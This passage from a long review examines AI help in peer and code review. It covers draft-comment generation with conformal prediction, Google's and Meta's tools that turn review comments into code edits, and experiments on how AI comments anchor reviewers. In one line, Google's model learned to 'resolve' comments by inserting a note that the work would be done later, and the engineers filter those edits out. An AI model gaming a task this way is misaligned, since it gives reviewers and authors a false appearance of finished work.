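| Reasoning | 95% | 97% | 97% |

The automated check agreed least with the students on specification. It scored −0.07 with one student and 0.11 with the other, on a scale corrected for lucky agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so its agreement was about what chance would produce. Yet this check removed 240 of the 339 remaining drafts. The agreement on reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because almost every draft that got that far passed, and a checker that passed every draft would have scored nearly as high.

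As a rough calculation, if each of four drafts independently had a 10.6% chance of passing everything, at least one would pass for about 36% of claims. Without the specification check, if drafts passed the evidence check at the same rate as before, each would have about a 36% chance, and at least one of four would pass for more than 80% of claims. The true figures would be lower, because drafts written for the same claim tend to succeed or fail together. Still, the choice of drafts and one bad check could explain most of the gap without any carelessness by the students.

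The calculation does not show that the students checked carefully, either. They accepted 59 drafts immediately, and Lu and colleagues recorded every draft, so other experts could still compare those 59 with the papers, which would be more informative than another simulation.

### More drafts, more reading

Several drafts give the reviewer a better chance of finding the comment they had in mind, but as the six students found, they also take more reading. A preregistered experiment in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) found a similar tradeoff on a different task. People who saw alternative routes through an analysis spent much longer on the task and reported more mental effort than people who did not. They also benefited, because their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range that the various analyses supported.

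*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who received several chatbot answers instead of one reported no statistically significant increase in workload. One explanation the paper offers is that they did not engage fully with the additional answers. Similarly, a reviewer who spends no longer on four drafts than on one has probably left three unread.

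The obvious remedy is to rank the drafts and show only the best few. Lu and colleagues tested this on the 68 interactions in which a student selected a draft. They scored drafts in several ways, including by the probability the language model assigned to its own text and by how close the draft's meaning was to the reviewer's claim. Combining those two scores put the selected draft first in 41.2% of cases, in the top two in 64.7%, and in the top three in 86.8%. With random ordering, the figures would have been 26.2%, 52.5% and 78.6%.

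The ranking is clearly better than chance at first place, but only a little better by third. Each claim has about four drafts, so showing three leaves the reviewer roughly one fewer to read, but hides the draft they would have chosen in about one of every eight claims.

### Choosing the cut-off by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for using past cases to decide where to cut the list. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe it as a way to turn any model's rough estimate of its own uncertainty into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

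The user first picks an error rate, written α, so that the target coverage is 1 − α. They then need a "nonconformity score", which is higher the worse an answer seems to fit the case, and a set of calibration cases for which the right answer is known. With n calibration cases, the user works out the score of the right answer in each, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

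$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold. For a new case X, the set C(X) contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold, and the right answer Y then satisfies

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

For review drafts, the draft the reviewer selected counts as the right answer. Lu and colleagues split their 68 interactions into 34 for calibration and 34 for testing, repeated this with five random splits, and averaged the results. One of their scores is the draft's place in the ranking, so the best-ranked draft scores 1 and the next scores 2.

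For a target of 80%, the threshold is the 28th smallest rank, because 35 × 0.8 = 28. If the 34 calibration cases follow the shares above, the selected draft ranked first in about 14 of them, in the top two in 22, and in the top three in 29 or 30. The 28th smallest rank is therefore 3, and the software shows the top three drafts. For a target of 60%, the threshold is the 21st smallest rank (35 × 0.6 = 21), which is 2, so the software shows the top two.

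The guarantee holds if the new case is the same kind of case as the 34 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 35 places in the sorted list, so it has 28 chances in 35, or 80%, of landing in the first 28. Ties can only raise this probability, and ranks tie often, so showing three drafts covers about 87% of the selected drafts in this example, above the target.

Lu and colleagues tested five targets, from 50% to 90%. On the same shares, the threshold is 2 for targets of 50% and 60%, and 3 for 70% and 80%, so a conference that chose 70% over 80% would change nothing. The threshold for 90% is 4, which for most claims means showing everything.

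### What remains when the score is only a rank

Lu and colleagues recommend conformal prediction because it can vary the number of drafts shown, with few when the system is confident and more when it is not. A threshold on rank alone cannot do this. If the threshold is 3, the reviewer gets the top three drafts whether the best is far ahead of the others or all are equally doubtful, and sees fewer only when the system wrote fewer than three. Used this way, conformal prediction is still a sensible method for choosing the number, which the software then applies to every claim.

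*Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023), the paper that Lu and colleagues cite for rank-based scores, makes the same point. In it, Huang, Xi and colleagues prove that sets built on rank alone, with a random tie-breaker, always contain either k or k − 1 answers for some fixed k. The tie-breaker decides which, regardless of how difficult the case is. They call this a shortcoming and fix it by putting the model's probability for its top answer back into the score.

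They had good reason to discard the other probabilities. They were sorting photographs into as many as 1,000 categories, where a long tail of unlikely answers can enlarge the set. For one model, using only the ranks cut the average set from 88 answers to 6. A reviewer with four drafts doesn't have a long tail of unlikely answers to remove.

Lu and colleagues also tested scores that kept their actual values and could therefore adapt to each claim. These generally did worse than the version that hardly adapted, with lower coverage for sets of similar size. The researchers had to leave the language model's probability for its whole text out of this test, because its values are not comparable from one claim to the next. A score that compared the best draft with the runner-up might do better than either version, though nobody has tested one on review comments.

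The loss matters because people seem to use the size of a set as information. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which members of the public named objects in awkward photographs, identified emotions in online comments, and classified names in sentences. Some always received the model's top three answers, and others received conformal sets, which varied in size but had the same coverage. The group with conformal sets was more accurate on all three tasks. Their sets were also smaller, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, so the gain may come partly from having fewer answers to consider. These tasks have one correct answer and take seconds, unlike a review comment, but the results give some reason to prefer sets that vary in size.

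### What the coverage figure promises a reviewer

Even a perfectly calibrated 80% is an average over many claims. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that people misread it as a statement about the particular set in front of them, and that a set does not show which of its members is more credible. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which the sets are always right for group A, who are 90% of people, and always wrong for group B, who are the rest. Coverage is still 90%. In reviewing, the drafts missing from the sets could all belong to the reviewers with the most unusual objections.

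The calibration set is also small, with 34 cases, and the actual coverage depends on which cases are in it. For a target of 80% and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates's formula gives a standard deviation of nearly seven percentage points, so one calibration could easily deliver 73% coverage and another 87%. Angelopoulos and Bates advise using about 1,000 cases for most purposes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows on synthetic data that coverage varies widely even with 100 cases.

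The promise also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. All 68 interactions came from six students, and a random split will usually put claims by the same student, often about the same paper, in both halves. The test therefore shows how well the threshold works for people whose choices helped to set it. A professor reviewing in another field might choose differently.

Lu and colleagues had to leave out the 13 interactions in which the student rejected every draft. If those are counted as failures, coverage falls from 80% of the remaining 68 interactions to 67% of all 81. But a reviewer whose favourite draft is missing may be happy with another one. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) handles this in other tasks by accepting any of several adequate answers, and by that standard the sets here would do better than their coverage suggests.

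Even with these adjustments, coverage does not measure whether a draft is true. A set counts as a success if it contains the selected draft, even if that draft cites a table that does not exist.

A shorter list also moves some of the choice from the reviewer to the software. A reviewer who types "the evaluation is too narrow" may have only a vague unease, and the draft that would have made it precise could be ranked fourth when only three are shown. If the ranking favours text to which the language model assigns high probability, the software will tend to hide less common criticisms. Most of this harm could be avoided with a button that shows the remaining drafts, so that a reviewer who recognises none of the first three can check the rest before giving up on the claim.

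## Google and Meta: turning a reviewer's comment into a code change

Only six students have tried judgment-grounded expansion, but thousands of engineers at Google and Meta have used a closely related method. A reviewer comments on a code change, and a model drafts an edit to address the comment. The human judgment again comes first, but here the reviewer writes the whole comment and the AI writes the fix. A second person, the author of the change, then decides whether to apply, alter or discard the edit.

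Google and Meta built these tools to save code authors time. According to *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024), a code author at Google spends about an hour of active work on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. The time authors need to address comments grows almost in proportion to their number.

### An invented example

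In this invented example, an author submits a function that runs when a shop dispatches an order:

```python
def order_dispatched(customer, order):
    send_receipt(customer, order)
    send_offer(customer)
```

The reviewer attaches a comment to the last line: "Skip customers who have unsubscribed." The model reads the code and the comment and drafts an edit that adds two lines:

```diff
 def order_dispatched(customer, order):
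+    if customer.unsubscribed:
+        return
     send_receipt(customer, order)
     send_offer(customer)
```

This does what the comment literally asks, but the reviewer only wanted these customers to stop getting offers. They still need their receipts. The author opens the draft, notices that the function now stops before it sends the receipt, and moves the check down a line. They write a test with an unsubscribed customer, confirm that the function sends a receipt and no offer, and upload the new version. The reviewer reads it and marks the comment as resolved.

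### Earlier attempts on public code

Researchers had tried this on open-source projects first. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite work by Tufano and colleagues in which the software implemented up to 31% of reviewers' comments. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT in Automated Code Refinement*, compared ChatGPT with CodeReviewer, a much smaller model trained for code review. The comparison used reviews from 2022 onwards, which were too recent to be in either model's training data. ChatGPT reproduced the human author's revised code exactly in 22.78% of cases and CodeReviewer in 15.50%.

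Exact match is a harsh test, since an edit that works perfectly but names a variable differently counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues' explanation of ChatGPT's failures is still useful. The model often lacked knowledge of the project, or the comment did not make clear where the change should go or what it should be. The comment about unsubscribed customers does not make clear what the change should be, although another engineer on the team might have understood it at once.

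### Training on past reviews

Both companies had many examples to train on, because an old review comment often comes with the edit the author made in response. Google trained its model on more than 3 billion examples of software work, about 60 million of them from code review. In each review example, the engineers inserted the reviewer's comment into the code as a programmer's note, and the model learned to predict the author's edit. The engineers then trained the model further on comments that humans had attached to particular lines.

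Limiting this further training to comments that authors had accepted immediately with a one-word "Done" improved recall, the share of all test comments for which the model produced the correct edit, by more than 20%. These edits were presumably closer to what the reviewers had asked for, because nobody had argued about them.

Meta's dataset was smaller, and people checked much of it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes how two experts reviewed 5,000 pairs of comments and edits, checking whether the comment required a code change and gave clear instructions, and whether the edit followed them. About 2,900 pairs passed. Contractors spent 14 weeks expanding the set to 18,000, and a classifier trained on human labels then added 46,000 more in less than a day. The classifier was right about 79% of the time on a test set, and Meta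 accepted its errors to get more data.

Meta tested its models and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 206 comments whose edits senior engineers had vetted. GPT-4o, which had not been trained on Meta's code, matched the author's edit exactly for 59% of them. A version of Meta's Llama model trained on the 2,900 pairs matched 63%, and one trained on all 64,000 matched 68%, a difference of only ten comments.

### Deciding which edits to show

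Google's model attaches a probability to each edit it drafts. The engineers run it on past reviews kept out of the training data and choose a probability cut-off so that a target share of the edits above it are correct. They started with a target of 70%, but early users found this too conservative, and lowering it to 50% did not reduce their satisfaction. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023) explain in *Resolving code review comments with ML* that a lower target produces more suggestions, but wrong ones waste developers' time and reduce their trust. In their offline tests, the model addressed 52% of comments at the 50% target, which apparently means it offered an edit for that share and about half of those edits were right. Google later lowered the target to 40%, once reviewers could reject edits before the author saw them.

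Google's engineers also drop edits more than five lines away from the comment and edits that only delete code. The model had learned to "resolve" some comments by adding a note that the work would be done later, and they drop those edits too.

At Meta, GPT-4o first judges whether a comment calls for a code change. If it does, Meta's model drafts an edit, and automated tools check whether the code still builds, passes its tests and satisfies the linters, which are programs that look for style problems and common mistakes. Instead of using a confidence cut-off, Meta shows the author the edit if it passes all these checks or if the reviewer explicitly approves it.

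Meta's checks catch broken code, which a confidence score could miss. But the first draft in the invented example isn't broken, so it would pass every check unless someone had already written a test with an unsubscribed customer.

### How often authors apply the edits

According to an often-quoted figure, code authors at Google resolve 7.5% of reviewers' comments by applying a model's edit. Frömmgen and colleagues report how many comments reached each stage in two versions of the tool.

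| Share of human review comments | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model drafted a confident edit | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| Reviewer let the edit through | (no such step) | 33.1% |
| Author opened the edit | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Author applied the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that the share had passed 8% by June 2024. At Meta, when GPT-4o wrote the edits, code authors applied them for about 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change. This rose to 16.1% with the first Llama model and to 19.75% with the second, in February 2025. Meta gave each Llama model to all its engineers at once, so these figures compare successive months, and the first period included Christmas.

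Meta's figure isn't comparable with Google's 7.5%, because Google counts all human comments, including questions and remarks that need no edit. Maddila and colleagues offer a closer comparison, though they do not claim that Meta's system is better. When Google's model had a confident edit for a comment, code authors applied it about 15% of the time. All these figures come from models that are now old, and current rates could well be higher.

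*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that only 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the projects it examined, so no tool of this sort could get near 100%.

An application rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because authors can apply a wrong edit or turn down a good one. In one of Google's examples, the reviewer suggested replacing a true-or-false label with something more descriptive. The model did this competently, but the author chose not to use the edit.

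### Google puts the edit in front of the reviewer

In the first version of Google's tool, only the author saw the model's edit. The most frequent complaint from early users came from reviewers, who disliked having a model "interpret" their comments for someone else. They worried especially about teaching, since new engineers learn local conventions from review comments. The second version therefore shows the edit beside the comment while the reviewer is still typing, and the reviewer can reject it.

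At first, reviewers approved only about half of the edits drafted from their own comments. This is good evidence that the preview was useful, because reviewers know best what they meant. The preview may also have helped raise the application rate from 4.9% to 7.5%, but Google made other changes at the same time, such as showing authors the edit without requiring a click.

However, the author receives the edit with a "Reviewed" label even if the reviewer does nothing with the preview, so the author cannot tell from the label whether the reviewer looked at the edit. Reviewers also often moved on to their next comment before the edit appeared, and Frömmgen and colleagues had to speed up the system so that more of them would see it.

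Showing the edit so early also makes the order of work less clear. Some reviewers typed "there is a library for" and stopped because they couldn't remember which one, and the model's edit supplied it. This is convenient, and probably harmless if the reviewer would recognise the library. But the reviewer has stated only part of a judgement and accepted the rest from the AI, much like a paper reviewer who types "the evaluation is weak" and picks from the drafts. Google's reviewers also reworded comments to get the edit they wanted. The rewording may make a comment clearer to the author too, or it may only help the model produce the right edit.

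### Meta's safety trial

Meta began by showing the AI edits to reviewers as well as authors, and tested the effect in a randomised controlled trial from 17 October to 21 November 2024. GPT-4o drafted edits from reviewers' comments for one group, while the control group got no AI edits. Maddila and colleagues use "safety" to mean that the tool should not slow down code review.

Reviews took longer with the AI's edits, so Meta withdrew the tool and investigated. Reviews were slower when more edits were displayed, even if people only looked at them without accepting or rejecting any. Engineers told Meta that they felt obliged to vet the AI's edits before they could accept a change. Reviewers were now checking the author's code and also code that a model had written in response to their comments.

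Meta then collapsed the edits on the reviewer's screen. Reviewers could still open them, and authors saw them as before. A second trial, which ran for about four weeks from 22 November, compared this design with no AI edits.

| Change compared with no AI edits | First trial: reviewers see the edits | Second trial: edits collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time a change spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
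| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Total time from publication to closure | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

The paper's text gives 5.5% for the second row of the first trial too, apparently by mistake. All three estimates of the slowdown are much smaller in the second trial, though it can't prove that the slowdown was zero. In both trials, authors applied edits for almost the same share of the comments that called for a code change (10.7% and 10.5%).

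Maddila and colleagues conclude by asking "should reviewers take on the responsibility of fixing authors' code?" and suggest that perhaps they should not. The result supports them as far as reviewers' time is concerned, because code authors applied only about a fifth of the edits they saw. Reviewers in the first trial must therefore have spent much of their extra effort on code that never went into the product.

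But Meta measured only how much time the vetting took, not how many bad edits it caught. If reviewers spotted edits that misread their comments, some of the extra 6.7% was worthwhile. Google reports that reviewers rejected many edits but, as Maddila and colleagues point out, not how long this took them. Neither company reports how often authors applied an edit that misread the comment, which would be the most useful figure for choosing between the two designs.

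### Who answers for a misread comment

The reviewer is responsible for whether the problem they raise is real and worth fixing. The author is responsible for the edit they accept, as they are for every other line of their change. Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that AI suggestions increasingly turn the author into a reviewer, and that applies here too, since the author now checks code they would once have written.

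Nobody is clearly responsible for the step between the two, working out what the comment means. An author who writes the edit themselves has to do this, and if the comment is ambiguous, they'll probably notice and ask. When a model drafts the edit, the author can skip this step. Suppose the author in the example had applied the first draft. Some customers would have stopped getting receipts. The author could say that the edit did exactly what the reviewer asked, and at Google they might add that it had a "Reviewed" label. The reviewer could say that their request was sensible and that the author had reported it done.

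The author should remain responsible for the final edit, because they know the code and chose to apply the edit. But the author can't be sure what the reviewer meant, so the reviewer also needs to check it. Checking the new version takes less work than checking the draft, since it contains only the edits that authors kept. Meta's design is therefore reasonable as long as reviewers read the new version before they approve it. If they approve the change along with their comments and don't return, nobody who knows what the comments meant will see the edit.

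### Checks that can catch it

Marking a comment resolved is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, points out that applying an edit, closing the discussion and fixing the problem are separate events. He suggests keeping executable tests for each comment and rerunning them whenever a later change touches code they depend on, because someone can undo a repair without touching the original lines.

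He tried this on artificial revision histories of 12 small Python programs. Every partial fix passed a test based only on the reviewer's example, but he had designed them to pass it. With three tests per comment, the system accepted a quarter of the partial fixes. In another experiment, an AI agent wrote three tests from the comment and the original code, without seeing any of the fixes. When the code still had a problem, it passed these tests 13% of the time. Real code would probably be harder to test.

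*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also has an AI turn human review comments into tests, which it uses to evaluate AI reviewers. It hides the tests from the coding agent that makes the edit, so the agent can't write code just to pass them. A company could test its own model's draft edits the same way.

However, a test written from an ambiguous comment can be wrong in the same way as the edit. Alenezi had a second agent write its own tests, which disagreed with his original tests in 7% of assessments. The disagreements were concentrated in three programs where the comment did not make the intention clear. In the invented example, an AI that reads "Skip customers who have unsubscribed" might well write a test to check that these customers receive nothing, and the faulty edit would pass it.

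The reviewer can prevent this by including the expected result in the comment: "An unsubscribed customer should get a receipt but no offer." This takes a few more seconds to type. The model then has less to infer, the author can check the draft against the expected result, and either of them can turn that result into a test.

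## Two experiments on when code reviewers see the AI's comments

Many AI review tools comment on a change before the reviewer does, which reverses the order that Google and Meta used. Of the 996 developers who described their use of AI for review in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 39% had used it to draft comments that they edited before posting. Some developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expect an AI to go through every change before a human does.

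Reviewers who see the AI's comments first risk anchoring on them. One experiment measured how many issues developers found when they started from an AI's review, and found that starting this way narrowed their attention. Another asked developers whether they would rather see the AI's view first or ask for it when they wanted it, and they mostly preferred to see it first.

### Forty-eight planted issues

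Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied 29 developers, 28 working professionals and one graduate student who had been a professional. They had 11.4 years of programming experience on average, and all but three had taken part in code review before. They reviewed six small programs, including a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines.

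The researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions, avoiding anything as obvious as a crash. Roughly three in ten were functional defects, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers instead of base 16. The rest, such as duplicated passages or outdated documentation, made the code harder to maintain.

Most of the developers reviewed three programs, each under a different condition. For one program, they had no AI review. For another, they started from a review that GPT-4 wrote in response to a simple request for a detailed review. For the remaining program, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that it was automatic. It simulated a tool far better than any available at the time.

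The supplied comments were already attached to the code when a developer opened the program. The developer could keep, reword or delete them and add others. Tufano and colleagues then selected 72 of the finished reviews, 24 for each condition, so that every condition covered the same programs equally often.

| Average per review, unless marked | No AI review | GPT-4 review first | Complete review first |
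|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (median in brackets) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

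### More issues, but no more of the serious ones

Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, on average. The table's figures give 81%, so the 89% is presumably the average of each review's percentage. The developers' final reviews contained about four more issues than the reviews they wrote unaided, and ran to 28 sentences compared with 16.

Most of the additions were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated issues from 1 (the author needn't fix it before approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. In one comment that both raters scored low, GPT-4 praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to explain it, although the code was already fairly clear. The raters agreed only loosely, but their scores were rarely at opposite ends of the scale.

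Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI did not help with high-severity issues, by which they mean the planted ones. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of these on average. Developers who started from those reviews included a median of 50% in their final reviews, the same as developers with no AI review. Tufano and colleagues infer that the AI's review biased the developers, who barely looked for planted issues beyond those it had identified.

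If a developer alone finds half the planted issues and GPT-4 independently finds 42%, together they should find roughly 71%, because both would miss only 29% (0.5 × 0.58). Together they actually found about 50%, which may mean that the developers searched less when they had GPT-4's comments. But GPT-4 and the developers probably didn't find issues independently. If GPT-4 had named only issues that a developer would have spotted anyway, the total would have stayed at 50% even if the developers had searched just as much.

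A later study makes such complete overlap less likely. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo review code from 179 pull requests in open-source projects. It raised about 2.4 times as many issues as the human reviewers but matched only 10% of theirs. In a sample of its additional comments, about 40% made a meaningful point. So people and this family of models seem to find different issues, at least in real projects, and a reviewer who made good use of the model's findings alongside their own should have gained something.

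The result is also imprecise. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, starting from GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the standard error was large. It implies a 95% range from half the odds to double. A developer who would find 50% of the issues unaided might therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 66% when starting from the review. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small, so it is safer to say that it found no evidence of a benefit than that there is none.

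### Where the developers commented

The clearest evidence of anchoring is in which lines the developers commented on. A typical review covered about the same number of lines in each condition, but developers without an AI review chose more varied lines. Their 24 reviews together covered 484 lines, compared with 371 with GPT-4's review and 407 with the complete review. In the Java number converter, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three developers who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues.

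This matters most to teams that ask for more than one reviewer. Two people who each independently find half the issues will together find three-quarters of them. If both start from the same AI review and end up finding the same half, the second person adds only another approval. A team could easily avoid this by letting only one reviewer see the AI's comments before reading the change, though nobody seems to have tested that.

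Developers still found some issues themselves. Subtracting the kept issues from the totals leaves an average of 4.7 issues of their own in the GPT-4 condition and 5.6 with the complete review, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. Tufano and colleagues recorded which lines received comments, not which lines the developers read, so someone who studied a function and found nothing wrong would look the same in these figures as someone who skipped it. The pooled totals come from an average of only two reviews of each version per condition, and the researchers don't test whether the difference between the totals could be due to chance.

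### What a better model would change

GPT-4 is an old model, and several of the results depend on how good it was. A newer model might name more of the serious issues, raise fewer trivial ones and write more briefly. The finding that AI-first reviewing uncovers no more serious issues could then easily fail, because a reviewer anchored on a good enough AI review can find more than an unanchored one. Developers given the complete review kept virtually everything in it, so they reported nearly all the planted issues, twice the share they found alone.

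Other results held even with the near-ideal tool, so a better model alone may not remove them. Developers saved no time with the complete review, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 when they wrote them all themselves. As a group, they still covered fewer different lines than unaided developers, and they were hardly more confident.

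These results could change as people get used to the tools. Developers who had worked with an accurate AI reviewer for a year might check its comments less and finish sooner, but they would give up some of the protection that a human reviewer is supposed to provide. The time differences were also not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. So the experiment gives no sign that AI saved time, but it does not prove that AI slowed anyone down.

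Evidence from working teams on how AI affects review time is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviews involving LLMs or bots generally took longer, but *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut the average review time by 23%. Neither result shows whether reviewers found more or fewer issues.

The complete review was also unusual because it contained nothing false, so the experiment can't show how developers would treat a convincing but mistaken comment from a tool that is nearly always right. Even for GPT-4's reviews, Tufano and colleagues report how many issues developers kept, but not how many of those were wrong. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about anchoring than about over-reliance.

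### Reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft rejected most AI comments

Reviewers have been much less satisfied with AI comments outside the laboratory. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft an assistant based on GPT-4o. Over six weeks and 587 reviews of real changes, the reviewers accepted 8.1% of its comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6% at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft as useful tips. Dealing with the comments took a median of 43 extra seconds per change.

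GPT-4o's comments were probably not ten times worse than GPT-4's. The reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft worked on their own companies' code, and an accepted comment went to a colleague who would have to act on it. The tools also had different defaults. In the laboratory, an AI comment stayed in the review unless the developer deleted it, while at Mozilla and Ubisoft the reviewer had to accept a comment before it counted.

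Defaults of this kind can affect how often people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers probably scrutinise comments more when a tool makes them choose each one than when it makes them remove the bad ones, and the first kind of tool takes designers very little effort to build.

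But acceptance rates can't be compared directly, because they depend so much on what counts as acceptance. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industrial study of another AI review tool, developers marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, which does not show that reviewers endorsed them.

A low acceptance rate also doesn't rule out anchoring, which can affect even a reviewer who rejects every comment. Olewicki and colleagues measured acceptance, time and later revisions, but they didn't plant issues to see what the reviewers missed.

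### When a pointer helps

Directing a reviewer's attention is sometimes helpful. Before language models wrote reviews, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing other people's comments biases a reviewer. They had 85 developers each review a change, and a separate psychological test found about 70% of them prone to availability bias, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Even so, according to Tufano and colleagues' summary, existing comments could help reviewers find particular types of bug they would otherwise have missed.

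In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tested a different kind of pointer, a tool called Gherald that shows how experienced the author of a change is and how many bugs the affected files and methods have had. In an experiment with 48 participants, those who had Gherald judged the risk of changes better and found more of the known defects. They also tended to find defects sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

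Gherald shows where problems are likely but doesn't describe them, so the reviewer still has to look for them. A reviewer who reads a finished comment may instead assume that somebody has already dealt with that code and that code without comments is fine. This would explain why Gherald helped and GPT-4's reviews did not, but it is only a guess because the two experiments used different code and different people.

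### Eye-tracking and the order of reading

Eye tracking could show whether anchored reviewers skip code or read it and find nothing to comment on, but the eye-tracking experiments published so far mostly examine how people read code they think an AI wrote. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 32 practitioners who reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool.

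The practitioners looked longer at a passage when it had the AI label. For one 25-line passage, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%, while for very short passages it was negligible. Many told the researchers that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they did not read it more closely. The extra time could still have gone into thinking. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether looking longer helped them find more.

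Some evidence suggests that knowing about an AI's involvement helps. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which developers were more likely to overlook flaws in the code's logic when they did not know that an LLM had contributed to it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that a label giving the author's seniority biased reviewers' ratings of code, but a label disclosing AI use did not. A label can apparently change how long people look at code without changing their verdict. None of these experiments varied when the reviewer saw an AI's comments.

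*First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on shopping, did vary the order. Participants saw an AI summary and user reviews, then rated their attitude to the product and their intention to buy it. The AI summary influenced their ratings more when they saw it first, while the user reviews had about the same influence in either position. Judging a product from other people's opinions differs greatly from finding a bug, because a code reviewer can check the code. But the experiment tested order directly, and its results support the worry about showing the AI's view first.

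### The WirelessCar experiment

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues describe an experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. They first interviewed seven employees about ordinary code review. The employees complained that large changes sat unreviewed because nobody dared to pick them up, and that they often lacked the background to understand a change. One said that stopping for even three minutes to review something meant losing 20 minutes of work. The employees wanted summaries and help finding bugs that are hard to spot by eye.

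The researchers then built a chat assistant on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It could look up the change, the surrounding code and the written requirements behind the change. They gave it two modes.

In the AI-first mode, the assistant gave reviewers a summary of the change and a list of possible problems before they started, and they could ask follow-up questions. In the on-request mode, it produced nothing until the reviewer asked. The researchers encouraged specific questions in this mode and discouraged requests for an overall summary. They designed the on-request mode partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' findings, hoping that reviewers would examine the whole change if the AI hadn't already highlighted parts of it.

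Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests from the company, one in each mode, and the researchers rotated which pull request went with which mode. Four developers were on the team that owned the code, and six were from other teams. The researchers watched, took notes and interviewed each developer afterwards.

The developers generally preferred the AI-first mode, but their preferences depended on the situation.

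| Situation | Mode that developers favoured | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code, or a new member of the team | AI first | The summary helps them get oriented |
| Large change | AI first | They would otherwise have to break the change down themselves |
| Small, low-risk change | AI first | The AI can do most of the work |
| Familiar code | On request, for some | They already have the background |
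| Reviewer wants full control | On request, for some | They can keep to their usual way of working |

The table reports developers' opinions more than their experience. Both pull requests were of similar, moderate size, so nobody compared the modes on a large or tiny change. The experiment included developers who knew the code and developers who didn't, so the preference by familiarity could have rested on experience. But the developer whom Aðalsteinsson and colleagues quote in favour of on-request help for familiar code came from another team and was imagining a codebase he or she knew. The paper describes the preferences in words such as "many" and "some", so it is unclear how many of the ten participants held each one.

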